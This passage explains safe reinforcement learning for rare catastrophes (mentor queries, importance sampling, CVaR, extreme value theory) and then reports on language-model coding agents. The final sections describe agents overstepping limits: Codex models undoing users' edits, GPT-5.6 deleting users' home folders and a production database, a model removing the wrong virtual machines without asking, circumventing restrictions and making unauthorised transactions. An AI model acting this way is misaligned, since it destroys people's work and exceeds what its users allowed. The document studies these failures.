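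Suppose the robot represents a junction only by the gap in the traffic, and two situations count as similar if their gaps differ by at most 1 second. The mentor has driven on with an 8-second gap and stopped with a 3-second gap.

| Current gap | Proposed action | Nearest example with the same action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | Drive on | 8 seconds | Drives on |
| 5 seconds | Drive on | 8 seconds | Asks |
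| 3.5 seconds | Drive on | 8 seconds | Asks |
| 3.5 seconds | Stop | 3 seconds | Stops |

In the third row, the robot has seen a very similar gap before, but the mentor stopped there, so that example doesn't support driving on.

The weighted list limits how often the agent chooses differently from the mentor, and the familiarity test limits the loss from each such choice. The algorithm uses a stricter test for longer runs. It queries the mentor more times in total, but in a smaller share of the rounds.

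The test depends on measuring similarity in a way that reflects danger. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry about the same cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a sound measure would have to treat them as very different. The agent must compute distances between situations perfectly, though it doesn't need a full description of what makes them similar. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built.

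### When a mistake changes everything afterwards

The 2024 model covers only the chance of catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which states the agent can reach later. The agent is never reset, some mistakes are permanent, and it may never see exactly the same state twice. An agent without help faces the same dilemma as the robot at the untested road.

The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that falls into the canal therefore keeps getting further behind the mentor, even though it would count as a success under the standard of eventual optimality.

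The researchers use the earlier result about catastrophe to prove that the average loss per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. Suppose that over a million steps the agent has a 1% chance of making a permanent mistake that the mentor would have avoided. Even if this mistake lost the agent all the reward from the run, the expected loss would be only 1% of that reward. If the chance of such a mistake approaches zero as runs get longer, the average loss does too.

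The guaranteed rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, halving that rate takes a run 16 times as long. With ten numbers, the run must be about 4 million times as long, because the agent needs examples throughout a ten-dimensional space. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

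### Learning from near misses and lesser harms

Plaut and colleagues also hope to find methods that don't need a mentor. They point out that someone who has had serious but not fatal food poisoning may become more careful about food, which their theory doesn't cover.

Near misses can provide far more evidence than disasters. Suppose the delivery robot has a near miss on one fast trip in 100, and there are 100 near misses for every collision. A penalty of 500 for each near miss lowers the average reward of a fast trip by 5, the same as a penalty of 50,000 for each collision. As calculated earlier, 61% of robots that learn only from collisions still wrongly prefer the fast route after 5,000 trips. By then, a robot that learns from near misses has had about 50 of them. It values the fast route at about −4, with a typical error of 0.7, so it almost certainly avoids that route.

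This works only if the designers know how often near misses turn into collisions, perhaps from accident records, and if the ratio is similar everywhere. At a blind corner with only ten near misses per collision, the robot would give collisions a tenth of the proper weight. Near misses also have to be hard to hide. If the program counts every sudden stop as a near miss, the robot can avoid the penalty by not braking.

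A learned world model can help even when there have been no near misses. A robot that has learned how its stopping distance increases with speed can predict a collision with a person without having to hit anyone. This works only if the model remains accurate beyond the speeds the robot has practised. The model also predicts only what will happen, so designers still have to specify how bad a collision is.

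### Evidence from unfamiliar environments

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether agents that had encountered a danger in a simulator would avoid it in new surroundings. They trained DQNs to reach a goal on small grids with one square of lava. After training on 1,000 layouts, the agents still stepped into lava on new ones. They did so less often when the value estimates of nine separately trained networks were averaged, or when a blocker was trained on the agent's own experience to stop dangerous actions.

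Similar averaging made no significant difference in CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to jump over lava. On the grid, the agent falls into the lava one step after its mistake, but in CoinRun it may land in the lava several steps after a bad jump, and it can't change course in mid-air. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this delay makes it harder for the agent to generalise about the danger.

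They also tested whether disagreement among five CoinRun agents could show when to call a person. After training on ten levels, disagreement helped predict catastrophes one step ahead but was less useful ten steps ahead. A warning one step before landing would come too late for an agent that had already jumped.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap in simulated diabetes treatment, where policies that met their safety limits in training often broke them with new patients. They tested eight safety-focused algorithms across three types of diabetes and three age groups. Adding a filter that predicted each action's effects with a learned model increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for two of the stronger algorithms. Glucose usually changes gradually, which probably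 makes harm easier to predict in time than a sudden collision would be.

Checking whether a robot can still recover also helps it succeed in unfamiliar environments. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained robots with a filter that checks whether a safe backup manoeuvre will remain possible within the limits of the robot's motors. In unseen simulated environments, the robots' success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than with CBF-RL, the method described earlier that combines a filter with a reward for safe proposals.

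The policy's success depended heavily on how it learned from the filter. During training, the program calculated exactly how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one. Replacing this calculation with a crude approximation cut success in one of the unfamiliar environments from 61.4% to 6.2%. On two real-world maps, the full method succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of attempts, so it still failed about a quarter of the time.

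### When caution prevents learning

An agent that treats everything new as dangerous also misses harmless improvements. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Gaskett found that judging actions by their worst possible outcomes did more harm than good. In the grid tests by Kenton and colleagues, agents with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than plain DQNs, but after training on more than 100 layouts, they solved fewer new ones. The researchers suggest the blocker was stopping too many safe moves.

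The pessimistic agents also don't distinguish well between serious and trivial dangers. If β is high enough, a robot will treat its first drive through a park and its first collision as equally bad, since both are worth zero in the worst case. It would give up almost any reward to avoid either. This protects pedestrians, but it doesn't give the robot a sensible harm weight.

A mentor can show the robot that the park is safe, but can't demonstrate something no mentor can do. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent could be unable to achieve even a harmless result if it requires superhuman performance. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can first prove those mentors safe.

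## Practising rare disasters and weighting the worst outcomes

Designers who know which disaster they fear can let the agent practise it in a simulator, as pilots practise engine failures. They can also have the agent judge actions by their worst outcomes instead of their average outcome. The two methods complement each other, because focusing on the worst outcomes teaches the agent nothing about a disaster it has never had, and practice supplies that evidence but doesn't make the agent more averse to risk.

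### Making collisions common

Suppose the delivery robot's designers build a simulator in which half of all fast trips end in a collision, instead of 1 in 10,000. The robot soon has plenty of collisions, but a plain average would put the fast route about 25,000 below the slow one, and the robot would accept almost any detour. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each result by a weight:

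weight = true probability ÷ probability in the simulator

A collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so its result of −49,999 counts as about −10. A clean trip has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so its result of +1 counts as about 2. The average of −10 and 2 is −4, which is the correct value.

After 100 simulated trips, this estimate has a typical error of 0.6. Matching that accuracy on real streets would take about 690,000 trips and 69 collisions. The weights also make the estimate more stable when the learner uses a constant step size. At a step size of 0.01, a real collision lowered the robot's estimate by 500, but a weighted one lowers it by only about 0.06, so the estimate stays close to −4.

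### Choosing how often to simulate a disaster

The algorithm that Frank and colleagues designed adjusts the rate of rare events as it learns, starting from one half. For each state, it keeps a running estimate of how much rare events contribute to the state's value, T, and how much normal events contribute, U. It then sets

simulated rate = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

For the robot, collisions contribute 0.0001 × −49,999, or about −5, and clean trips contribute about +1. The algorithm would therefore simulate collisions on about 83% of trips. It would hardly ever simulate an equally rare event with a penalty of only 10.

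On the randomly generated environments, the algorithm did almost as well as an older method that requires every transition probability to be known and controllable. In the telecommunications task, it raised the chance of a link failure on any given day from 0.9% to 15.5%, as if each link failed every 54 days instead of every four years. The algorithm's estimates settled much faster than those of ordinary TD learning.

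The algorithm needs to know the true rate of the rare event. If the robot's designers thought collisions happened on 1 trip in 100,000, each collision would get a tenth of its proper weight, and the fast route would seem worth +0.5 instead of −4. More simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the designers set the simulator's collision rate. Frank and colleagues say that a program could learn the true rate from data but expect this to be difficult in practice. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 384 real collisions, as calculated earlier.

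### Searching for dangers

The algorithm also needs the important event to be specified in advance, whereas *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) learns which events matter, using a simulator with adjustable conditions, such as wind. It alternates between two updates. One improves the policy, using importance weights so that the policy is still trained to maximise expected reward under real conditions. The other changes how often the simulator produces each condition to make the policy's updates less noisy, which favours rare conditions that have a large effect on reward.

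One test of OFFER used a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. An ordinary policy-gradient learner improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall, because the rare episodes dominated the total penalty. OFFER learned to simulate the rare episodes about 80% of the time and did far better overall, although it learned the normal episodes more slowly. In a harder version, the rare event happened only when two conditions coincided, and OFFER learned to make both conditions common in simulation.

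OFFER has to encounter a rare event before it can learn to simulate that event more often. An event that occurs in 1% of episodes turns up quickly, but one that requires an unusual combination of ten conditions might never occur during training.

Designers can also search for failures in an agent they have already trained. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoid robots to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Agents had fallen much more often earlier in training, so Uesato and colleagues used records from that period to train a network that predicts the chance of a fall from a given starting pose. To find a failure, they drew many random poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

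The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. Reusing the poses that had led to falls in training took about 10,000. In a driving simulator, the search found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

The same network can help estimate how often the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues show that the most efficient method is to sample starting poses in proportion to their natural frequency multiplied by the square root of their failure probability, and then reweight the results. If two poses are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, it is sampled ten times as often. An inaccurate network makes the test slower but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as every pose has some chance of being sampled.

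The search depends on the finished agent failing in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. The Road Runner agent described earlier eventually died in a way unlike the deaths its blocker had learned from, and a search based on those early deaths could have missed that failure too.

### Traffic that tests a car

Weights become harder to use when a disaster depends on a long series of events, because the weights for successive events multiply. Suppose a simulated driver makes 50 choices between two equally likely manoeuvres, and the simulator picks the more dangerous one 75% of the time. The average squared weight grows by a third with each choice and reaches about 1.8 million after 50. A few runs with very large weights can then determine almost all of the estimate. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note that earlier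 adaptive methods did not scale well to long tasks, and propose two methods that were more accurate on a control task.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid most of this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by changing very little of the traffic. The vehicles around the car under test behave like those in recorded traffic, except at critical moments, when one of them becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. A neural network learns how likely that manoeuvre should be.

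Feng and colleagues trained such networks only on data from critical moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, this removes long periods in which everyone behaves as expected but keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers discarded 99.3% of the steps and the network learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

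The table shows how many test drives they needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | With ordinary traffic | With trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
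| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

(On the test tracks, the real car drove among virtual vehicles.)

On the 400-metre highway, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary traffic and once in 310 with the trained traffic. After reweighting, the two methods gave similar rates for each type of crash. Reweighting works only if the trained traffic can still cause every kind of crash that ordinary traffic can. When Feng and colleagues used the unfinished traffic policy to gather its own training data, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

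In these experiments, the traffic was trained to test the car. Feng and colleagues leave it to future work to train the car itself on the resulting near misses.

Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this kind of training is difficult because a car has fewer of the dangerous encounters it needs to learn from as it becomes safer. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if only one example in a million is informative, training on every example makes a network's updates at least a million times as variable as training on the informative ones alone.

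The proof assumes that the discarded examples have no effect on average. This is reasonable for traffic that is learning to cause crashes, but not for the delivery robot, because the fast route's whole benefit comes from uneventful trips. With a penalty of 8,000, the fast route is worth 0.2 more than the slow one, but a robot that learned only from collisions would value it at −0.8 and wrongly avoid it.

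Dangerous moments are also hard to identify. According to *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), existing predictors tend to be too cautious or to miss dangerous events, because they also have few examples to learn from.

### What the simulator leaves out

An agent can practise only the disasters that its simulator can produce. The simulations by Feng and colleagues cover moving vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather or roadworks. A car could therefore do well in all of their tests and still be dangerous on ice.

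The simulator must also be accurate in the situations with the least real data. Liu and Feng warn that small errors in simulating how other people behave can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, if simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way, the car may learn to rely on them doing so.

The true rates also have to be estimated. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) assumes a distribution of normal traffic conditions and estimates how often a car's safety measure falls below a threshold. If that distribution contains too few drunk drivers, the estimate will be too low, however many simulations the testers run.

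### Averaging over the worst outcomes

Even a perfect simulator doesn't change the agent's objective. With a collision penalty of only 1,000, the robot would take the fast route however much it practised.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. At the 1% level, it is the average over the worst 1% of trips. Collisions happen on 0.01% of fast trips, so they make up one in 100 of the worst 1%. With a penalty of 50,000, the CVaR of the fast route relative to the slow one is

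1 − 50,000/100 = −499

A robot that maximises CVaR at this level would give up to 500 units per trip to avoid the risk, compared with 5 for an ordinary learner. With the light penalty of 1,000, the CVaR is −9, so the robot would still take the slow route.

A robot that uses CVaR should still risk a collision when the chance of one is small enough. If the penalty for a collision is 50,000, an ordinary learner should take the fast route when that chance is below 1 in 50,000, and a learner that uses CVaR at the 1% level should take it when the chance is below 1 in 5 million.

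An ordinary value estimate is an average, so it can't show what happens in the worst 1% of cases. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of possible total rewards, often as a set of quantiles. The 1% quantile is the value that 1% of outcomes fall below. A simple algorithm raises its estimate of this quantile by 0.01 times the learning rate after a result above it, and lowers it by 0.99 times the learning rate after a result below it. The updates balance on average when 1% of results fall below the estimate. In tasks with many steps, the result is the current reward plus a discounted sample from the distribution for the next state.

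The size of the change doesn't depend on how far a result falls below the quantile, so the program learns how severe a disaster is only if some of its quantiles are low enough to fall within the range of disasters. Suppose the robot tracks 100 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest at 0.5%. Collisions make up only the lowest 0.01% of outcomes, so all 100 quantiles settle at +1. The robot would calculate a CVaR of +1 for the fast route, even after many collisions.

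### Ten data points

A program that stores every result avoids that problem but still needs enough disasters. In 1,000 episodes, the worst 1% is ten episodes. About 90% of batches of 1,000 fast trips contain no collision, so all ten of the worst results are +1 and the robot prefers the fast route. Another 9% contain exactly one collision, which gives an estimated CVaR of −4,999 and exaggerates the loss tenfold. Choosing a stricter level doesn't help a robot that has had no collisions, because its worst results are the same as all the others.

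The simulator can supply the missing collisions. After 100 simulated trips, half of them with collisions, the program can sort the results from worst to best and take them in that order until their weights add up to 1% of the total. The weighted average of those results is about −499, with a typical error of 50. The robot then has enough collisions to judge the risk and an objective that gives them extra weight.

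*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) points out that importance sampling requires knowing which conditions to make more common. For a large portfolio of complicated investments, perhaps nobody knows which combination of market movements would cause the worst losses.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

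Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses that are too rare to appear in the data. Its central theorem covers a wide range of distributions and shows that, above a high enough threshold, losses approximately follow a family of curves called the generalised Pareto distribution. If a loss exceeds the threshold, the probability that it does so by more than y is about

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A larger ξ means that extreme losses are more common.

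Suppose an agent loses more than 100 in 5% of its episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it has about 50 such losses, which is enough to fit a curve. If the fit gives a scale of σ = 50 and a shape of ξ = 0.4, the agent should lose more than about 1,480 only once in 10,000 episodes, although it has probably never had a loss that large. This estimate is very sensitive to the shape, falling to about 720 if ξ is 0.2 and rising to about 3,490 if ξ is 0.6. An error of 0.2 in ξ is typical with only 50 losses. Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the theorem's approximation may then be poor.

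Davar and colleagues used this method to estimate CVaR while training a policy. In their first test, each update used 2,000 simulated losses and aimed to reduce the average of the worst 0.2%, only four losses. Fitting a curve to a larger set of losses brought the policy to the best setting faster than averaging the four, especially when extreme losses were more common. The test favoured the method because the losses exactly followed the assumed curve.

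They then applied it to a bank that has sold a stock option and wants to limit its worst losses. The policy was a single number, the proportion of one type of risk to hedge. A separate calculation with a million simulated price histories for each setting put the best proportion at about 60%. Neither method reached this value exactly, but the fitted curve got closer than simple averaging did, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 histories per update than with 10,000.

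In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined fitted curves with distributional learning. They trained three simulated robots to run or hop. Each step on which a robot exceeded a limit on its speed or tilt carried a 5% chance of a large penalty. Robots trained with the fitted curve exceeded the limit on about 3% to 4% of steps, compared with 11% to 56% for three other risk-averse methods.

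They also made the objective stricter for one of the robots, so that it focused on the worst 1% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%. When trained with the other methods, that robot still broke the speed limit on 30% to 47% of steps. This fits the argument that a more cautious objective can't make up for a poor estimate of the tail.

The penalties in these tests weren't very rare, however. A robot that stayed above the limit for 100 steps would receive about five. When the researchers reduced the chance of a penalty from 10% to 3%, robots trained with the fitted curve broke the limit on 6.4% of steps instead of 1.1%. The choice of threshold mattered even more. Fitting the curve to the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 4% raised the share of steps above the limit from 2.9% to 35%. The program also fits the curve to samples from the network's estimate of the tail, so the curve adds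 no information about disasters missing from that estimate.

Davar and colleagues had to test a small change to each of the policy's parameters separately, which is impractical for a neural network. The October 2026 extension by Pérez Mendoza and Godin calculates the effect of all the parameters at once. They trained networks with four hidden layers to hedge an option on a stock whose price occasionally jumps, aiming to reduce the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. If the program can't find a threshold above which the curve fits the losses well, it averages the worst observed losses instead.

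In 100,000 ordinary simulated markets, networks trained with and without the fitted curve performed almost identically. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also tested them on 3,000 markets from the most extreme 0.1%. The average hedging loss was 10.03 with the curve and 17.49 without it, and the largest loss was 84.36 with it and 114.27 without it. Networks trained with the curve still did better when the training data was cut from 400,000 price histories to 50,000. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that these results don't show an equal reduction in risk across all markets. In a separate experiment, both kinds of network eventually reached similar CVaR on validation data, although training with the curve was faster and more stable at first.

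### When the disaster is of a different kind

At the simulation's jump rate, about 2.5% of price histories contain at least one jump, so the hedging networks had more than 1,200 such histories to learn from even in the smallest training set. The fitted curve had to extrapolate only from large jumps to larger ones.

The delivery robot's smaller losses could be much less informative. Suppose traffic delays make it lose more than 2 units on 5% of fast trips, and the curve that fits these losses has a scale of 1 and a shape of 0. The curve then predicts a loss of more than about 8 units only once in 10,000 trips. But in a collision, which is just as rare, the robot loses 50,000 units. The curve can describe the delays perfectly and still miss the collisions, because delays and collisions have different causes. A statistical test of the fit would not reveal the problem, since it uses only the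 losses the robot has had.

The theorem still holds here, but it applies only above a high enough threshold. That threshold would have to be higher than any ordinary delay, and a robot that has never had a collision has no losses that large.

Designers may be able to get around this by measuring something that leads up to the disaster. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* uses a continuous safety measure instead of recording only whether an accident happened. If the robot recorded how close it came to each pedestrian, a collision would be the extreme end of a range it encounters every day, and a curve fitted to those distances could help estimate how often collisions happen. But the distances wouldn't reveal the risk of a battery fire, so someone would have to think of that danger and add it to the simulator.

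## Language-model agents trained in sandboxes

Unlike the robots and game-playing agents described so far, which started training with no knowledge of the world, a language model starts with a great deal of it from learning to predict text that people wrote, including accounts of deleted databases and lost work. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn the model into an agent that writes software or operates a computer. Much of this training takes place in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that the training program sets up for a task and then deletes.

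### Attempts, scores and disposal

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. The training program starts a sandbox that contains faulty software, the tools to edit and run it, and a set of tests. The model reads files, runs commands, receives the output and changes the code until it ends the attempt.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop at the Chinese company DeepSeek. After each attempt, a program calculates a score from signals such as the share of tests that pass, and the learning algorithm uses the scores to update the model. Agents that operate browsers and desktop applications can train the same way in sandboxes with a graphical interface.

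Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, contrasts this kind of training, in which a program assigns the reward, with training against a learned model of human preferences. A program applies its checks consistently, but the reward reflects only what it checks. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

If the model deletes a file in the sandbox, the file is still missing when the model runs its next command. When the attempt ends, the platform shuts the sandbox down, and any damage disappears with it.

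Huang and colleagues treat damage as a normal hazard of this work. They warn that agents may corrupt file systems, use up resources or interfere with other parts of the system, which can disrupt other jobs on the same machine. Their platform restricts what agents can reach and helps engineers diagnose failures. These restrictions protect the platform, but they teach the model to behave differently only if a forbidden command also lowers its score. The blockers that silently replaced an agent's actions had the same limitation.

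### What destruction costs during training

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. Deleting a file that the tests need turns a 1 into a 0, so the model learns not to do that. Deleting a user's photos doesn't change the score, because the tests don't depend on them, and a sandbox built for fixing a bug probably doesn't contain any. The model can lose at most 1 point, so an attempt that wipes the disk gets the same 0 as one that fails because of a misspelled variable.

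One unit of DeepSeek's platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a mistake that occurs in one sandbox in 100,000 would happen about 30 times a day, which is plenty to learn from. The model is therefore more like the robot whose simulator gave a penalty of only 50 for a collision than the robot that has never had one, because its accidents are common but lightly penalized.

A model can become careless if accidents in training have only minor consequences, even if it never learns to prefer destruction. Suppose it is about to delete a folder that it thinks it created, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is wrong. Looking inside first would take time and lower its chance of finishing the task by 0.001. In the sandbox, a wrong deletion is at most as bad as one failed task, so checking prevents an average loss of at most 0.0001 failed tasks and isn't worthwhile. On a real computer,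 a wrong deletion might be as bad as 1,000 failed tasks. Checking would then prevent an average loss equivalent to 0.1 failed tasks, a hundred times the loss from the delay.

To make damage lower the score, developers would need to put something worth protecting in the sandbox, detect when the model harms it, and choose a penalty. With group-normalised advantages, a very large penalty may have little more effect than a small one.

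### Codex and the simulated user

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence about destructive behaviour and how training affects it. Its coding agent, Codex, can run commands that delete folders or discard unsaved changes to a project. According to the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they found edits that a user had made while the model was working.

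A plausible reason is that an agent training alone in a sandbox seldom encounters anyone else's work. If a file changes unexpectedly, the agent probably changed it itself, so restoring the old version is sensible. On a shared project, the same habit destroys a colleague's work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives this explanation some support, reporting that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than its predecessor did.

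OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user to the sandbox. While the model worked, the simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model received a reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its next two coding models, the second of which was GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

The reward for leaving the edits alone has to outweigh what the model gains by undoing them. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and undoing the edits raises the model's chance of passing from 60% to 70%. A model scored only on the tests does better on average by undoing them, so the reward for leaving them alone must be more than 0.1. But if that reward is the same whether the edits are a stray comment or a month's work, the model doesn't learn which loss is worse.

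OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The scores below, out of 1, come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.5 card and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Sol, Terra and Luna are the large, medium and small versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | December 2025 card | April 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
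| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | | | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | | | 0.73 |

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.05 higher than the model before it, but that model had already gained 0.04 over its own predecessor. The largest gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, but at the same time OpenAI began instructing the model, in one version of Codex, to ask the user about conflicting edits.

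According to the July card, OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. It tried to train that caution into GPT-5.6 so that the model wouldn't need the prompts. Sol's lower score may therefore mean that some of the earlier models' caution came from the prompts. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi approves of building the protection into the model but calls the decline scary. Sol still scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had trained with the simulated user, though OpenAI warns that results can shift slightly between cards.

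A model can also avoid destruction by doing very little, so OpenAI reports how often models finish the task correctly without overwriting anything. On these deliberately difficult tasks, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32.

A second test suggests that the models had learned something narrow. After a long session, they had to undo their own changes while leaving the user's alone. For preserving the user's work, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.18 and GPT-5.3-Codex only 0.08, though the latter had scored 0.88 on the first test. Both had trained with the simulated user. OpenAI then trained models on this kind of clean-up, again with simulated user work to protect. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and 0.52 for undoing exactly its own changes, compared with 0.18.

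A model can learn not to undo edits that appear while it is working and still delete the same user's files when someone tells it to tidy up, much like a robot that avoids only the junction where it had its collisions.

### Deletions on users' computers

By default, Codex also runs in a sandbox when people use it. It has no network access and can change files only in the current project. The sandbox works like a permanent blocker, but users can turn it off by giving Codex full access to the computer.

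In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos, who had been using full-access mode, lost a production database.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, on why OpenAI's model deleted users' personal folders. In most of the cases OpenAI investigated, the model had full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands. It tried to point HOME, the setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

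The same mistake in a training sandbox would probably have deleted a folder containing nothing of value, and the model might still have passed its tests. The incident illustrates how harmless accidents in training could teach carelessness, but it doesn't show that training caused the deletions, since people also delete the wrong folder by accident even though their mistakes have lasting consequences. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full-access mode, and promised more safeguards.

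Sol made a worse decision inside OpenAI, where a user had allowed it to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated on a server. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on those machines and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

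### Measuring rare harm in ordinary work

Tests full of traps can't show how often a model does damage in normal use. OpenAI estimates this by replaying its employees' past coding sessions up to a certain point and letting a new model continue. Another model simulates outside systems' responses, so nothing real is at risk. An automated monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring or uploading private files.

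The replays are fairly realistic. When OpenAI gave Sol pairs of continuations, one real and one that Sol had simulated, and asked it to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking both had a level 3 rate of 0.01%, and Sol's was higher. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol's most common type of level 3 behaviour at about 0.25% of tasks. Zvi identifies this type as circumventing restrictions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Sol destroys data.

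OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a clear improvement in the next model. In 54,218 matched tasks, the monitor flagged Sol for level 3 behaviour 73 times (0.135%) and Astra 34 times (0.063%), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sol's total here is lower than the July figure for circumvention alone, so its rate evidently depends on the choice of tasks and the monitor. Comparisons between models in the same test are therefore more reliable than comparisons between cards.

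OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces with email, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is a policy on when the model should ask the user for approval. The table shows how often each outcome occurred.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
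|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Astra's rates were much lower even without the policy. OpenAI says it changed many parts of training, from the initial text to the scoring during reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which change mattered most. A rate of 0.0% also doesn't rule out rare disasters. By the rule of three, 1,000 attempts without a destructive action would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000.

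### Knowing about a harm and avoiding it

A language model can learn that deleting a database can be disastrous without ever deleting one, because its initial training text includes manuals, incident reports and complaints from people who ran the wrong command. This removes one of the main obstacles the delivery robot faced. But the harm weight depends on what a model does, and a model that can describe a harm correctly may still do little to avoid it.

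Sol often seems to have had the relevant knowledge. OpenAI reports that Sol's written reasoning described planned deletions and changes to existing files more explicitly than GPT-5.5's did. After removing the wrong virtual machines, Sol could identify what might have been lost.

The confirmation policy provides stronger evidence. It consisted only of instructions, yet Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%. A model that couldn't tell which actions were dangerous would have had to ask about nearly everything to achieve this. Sol probably could recognise most of the destructive actions but didn't treat them as a reason to stop until the policy required it to. The policy did not reduce service disruption, so Sol may have been worse at recognising that danger.

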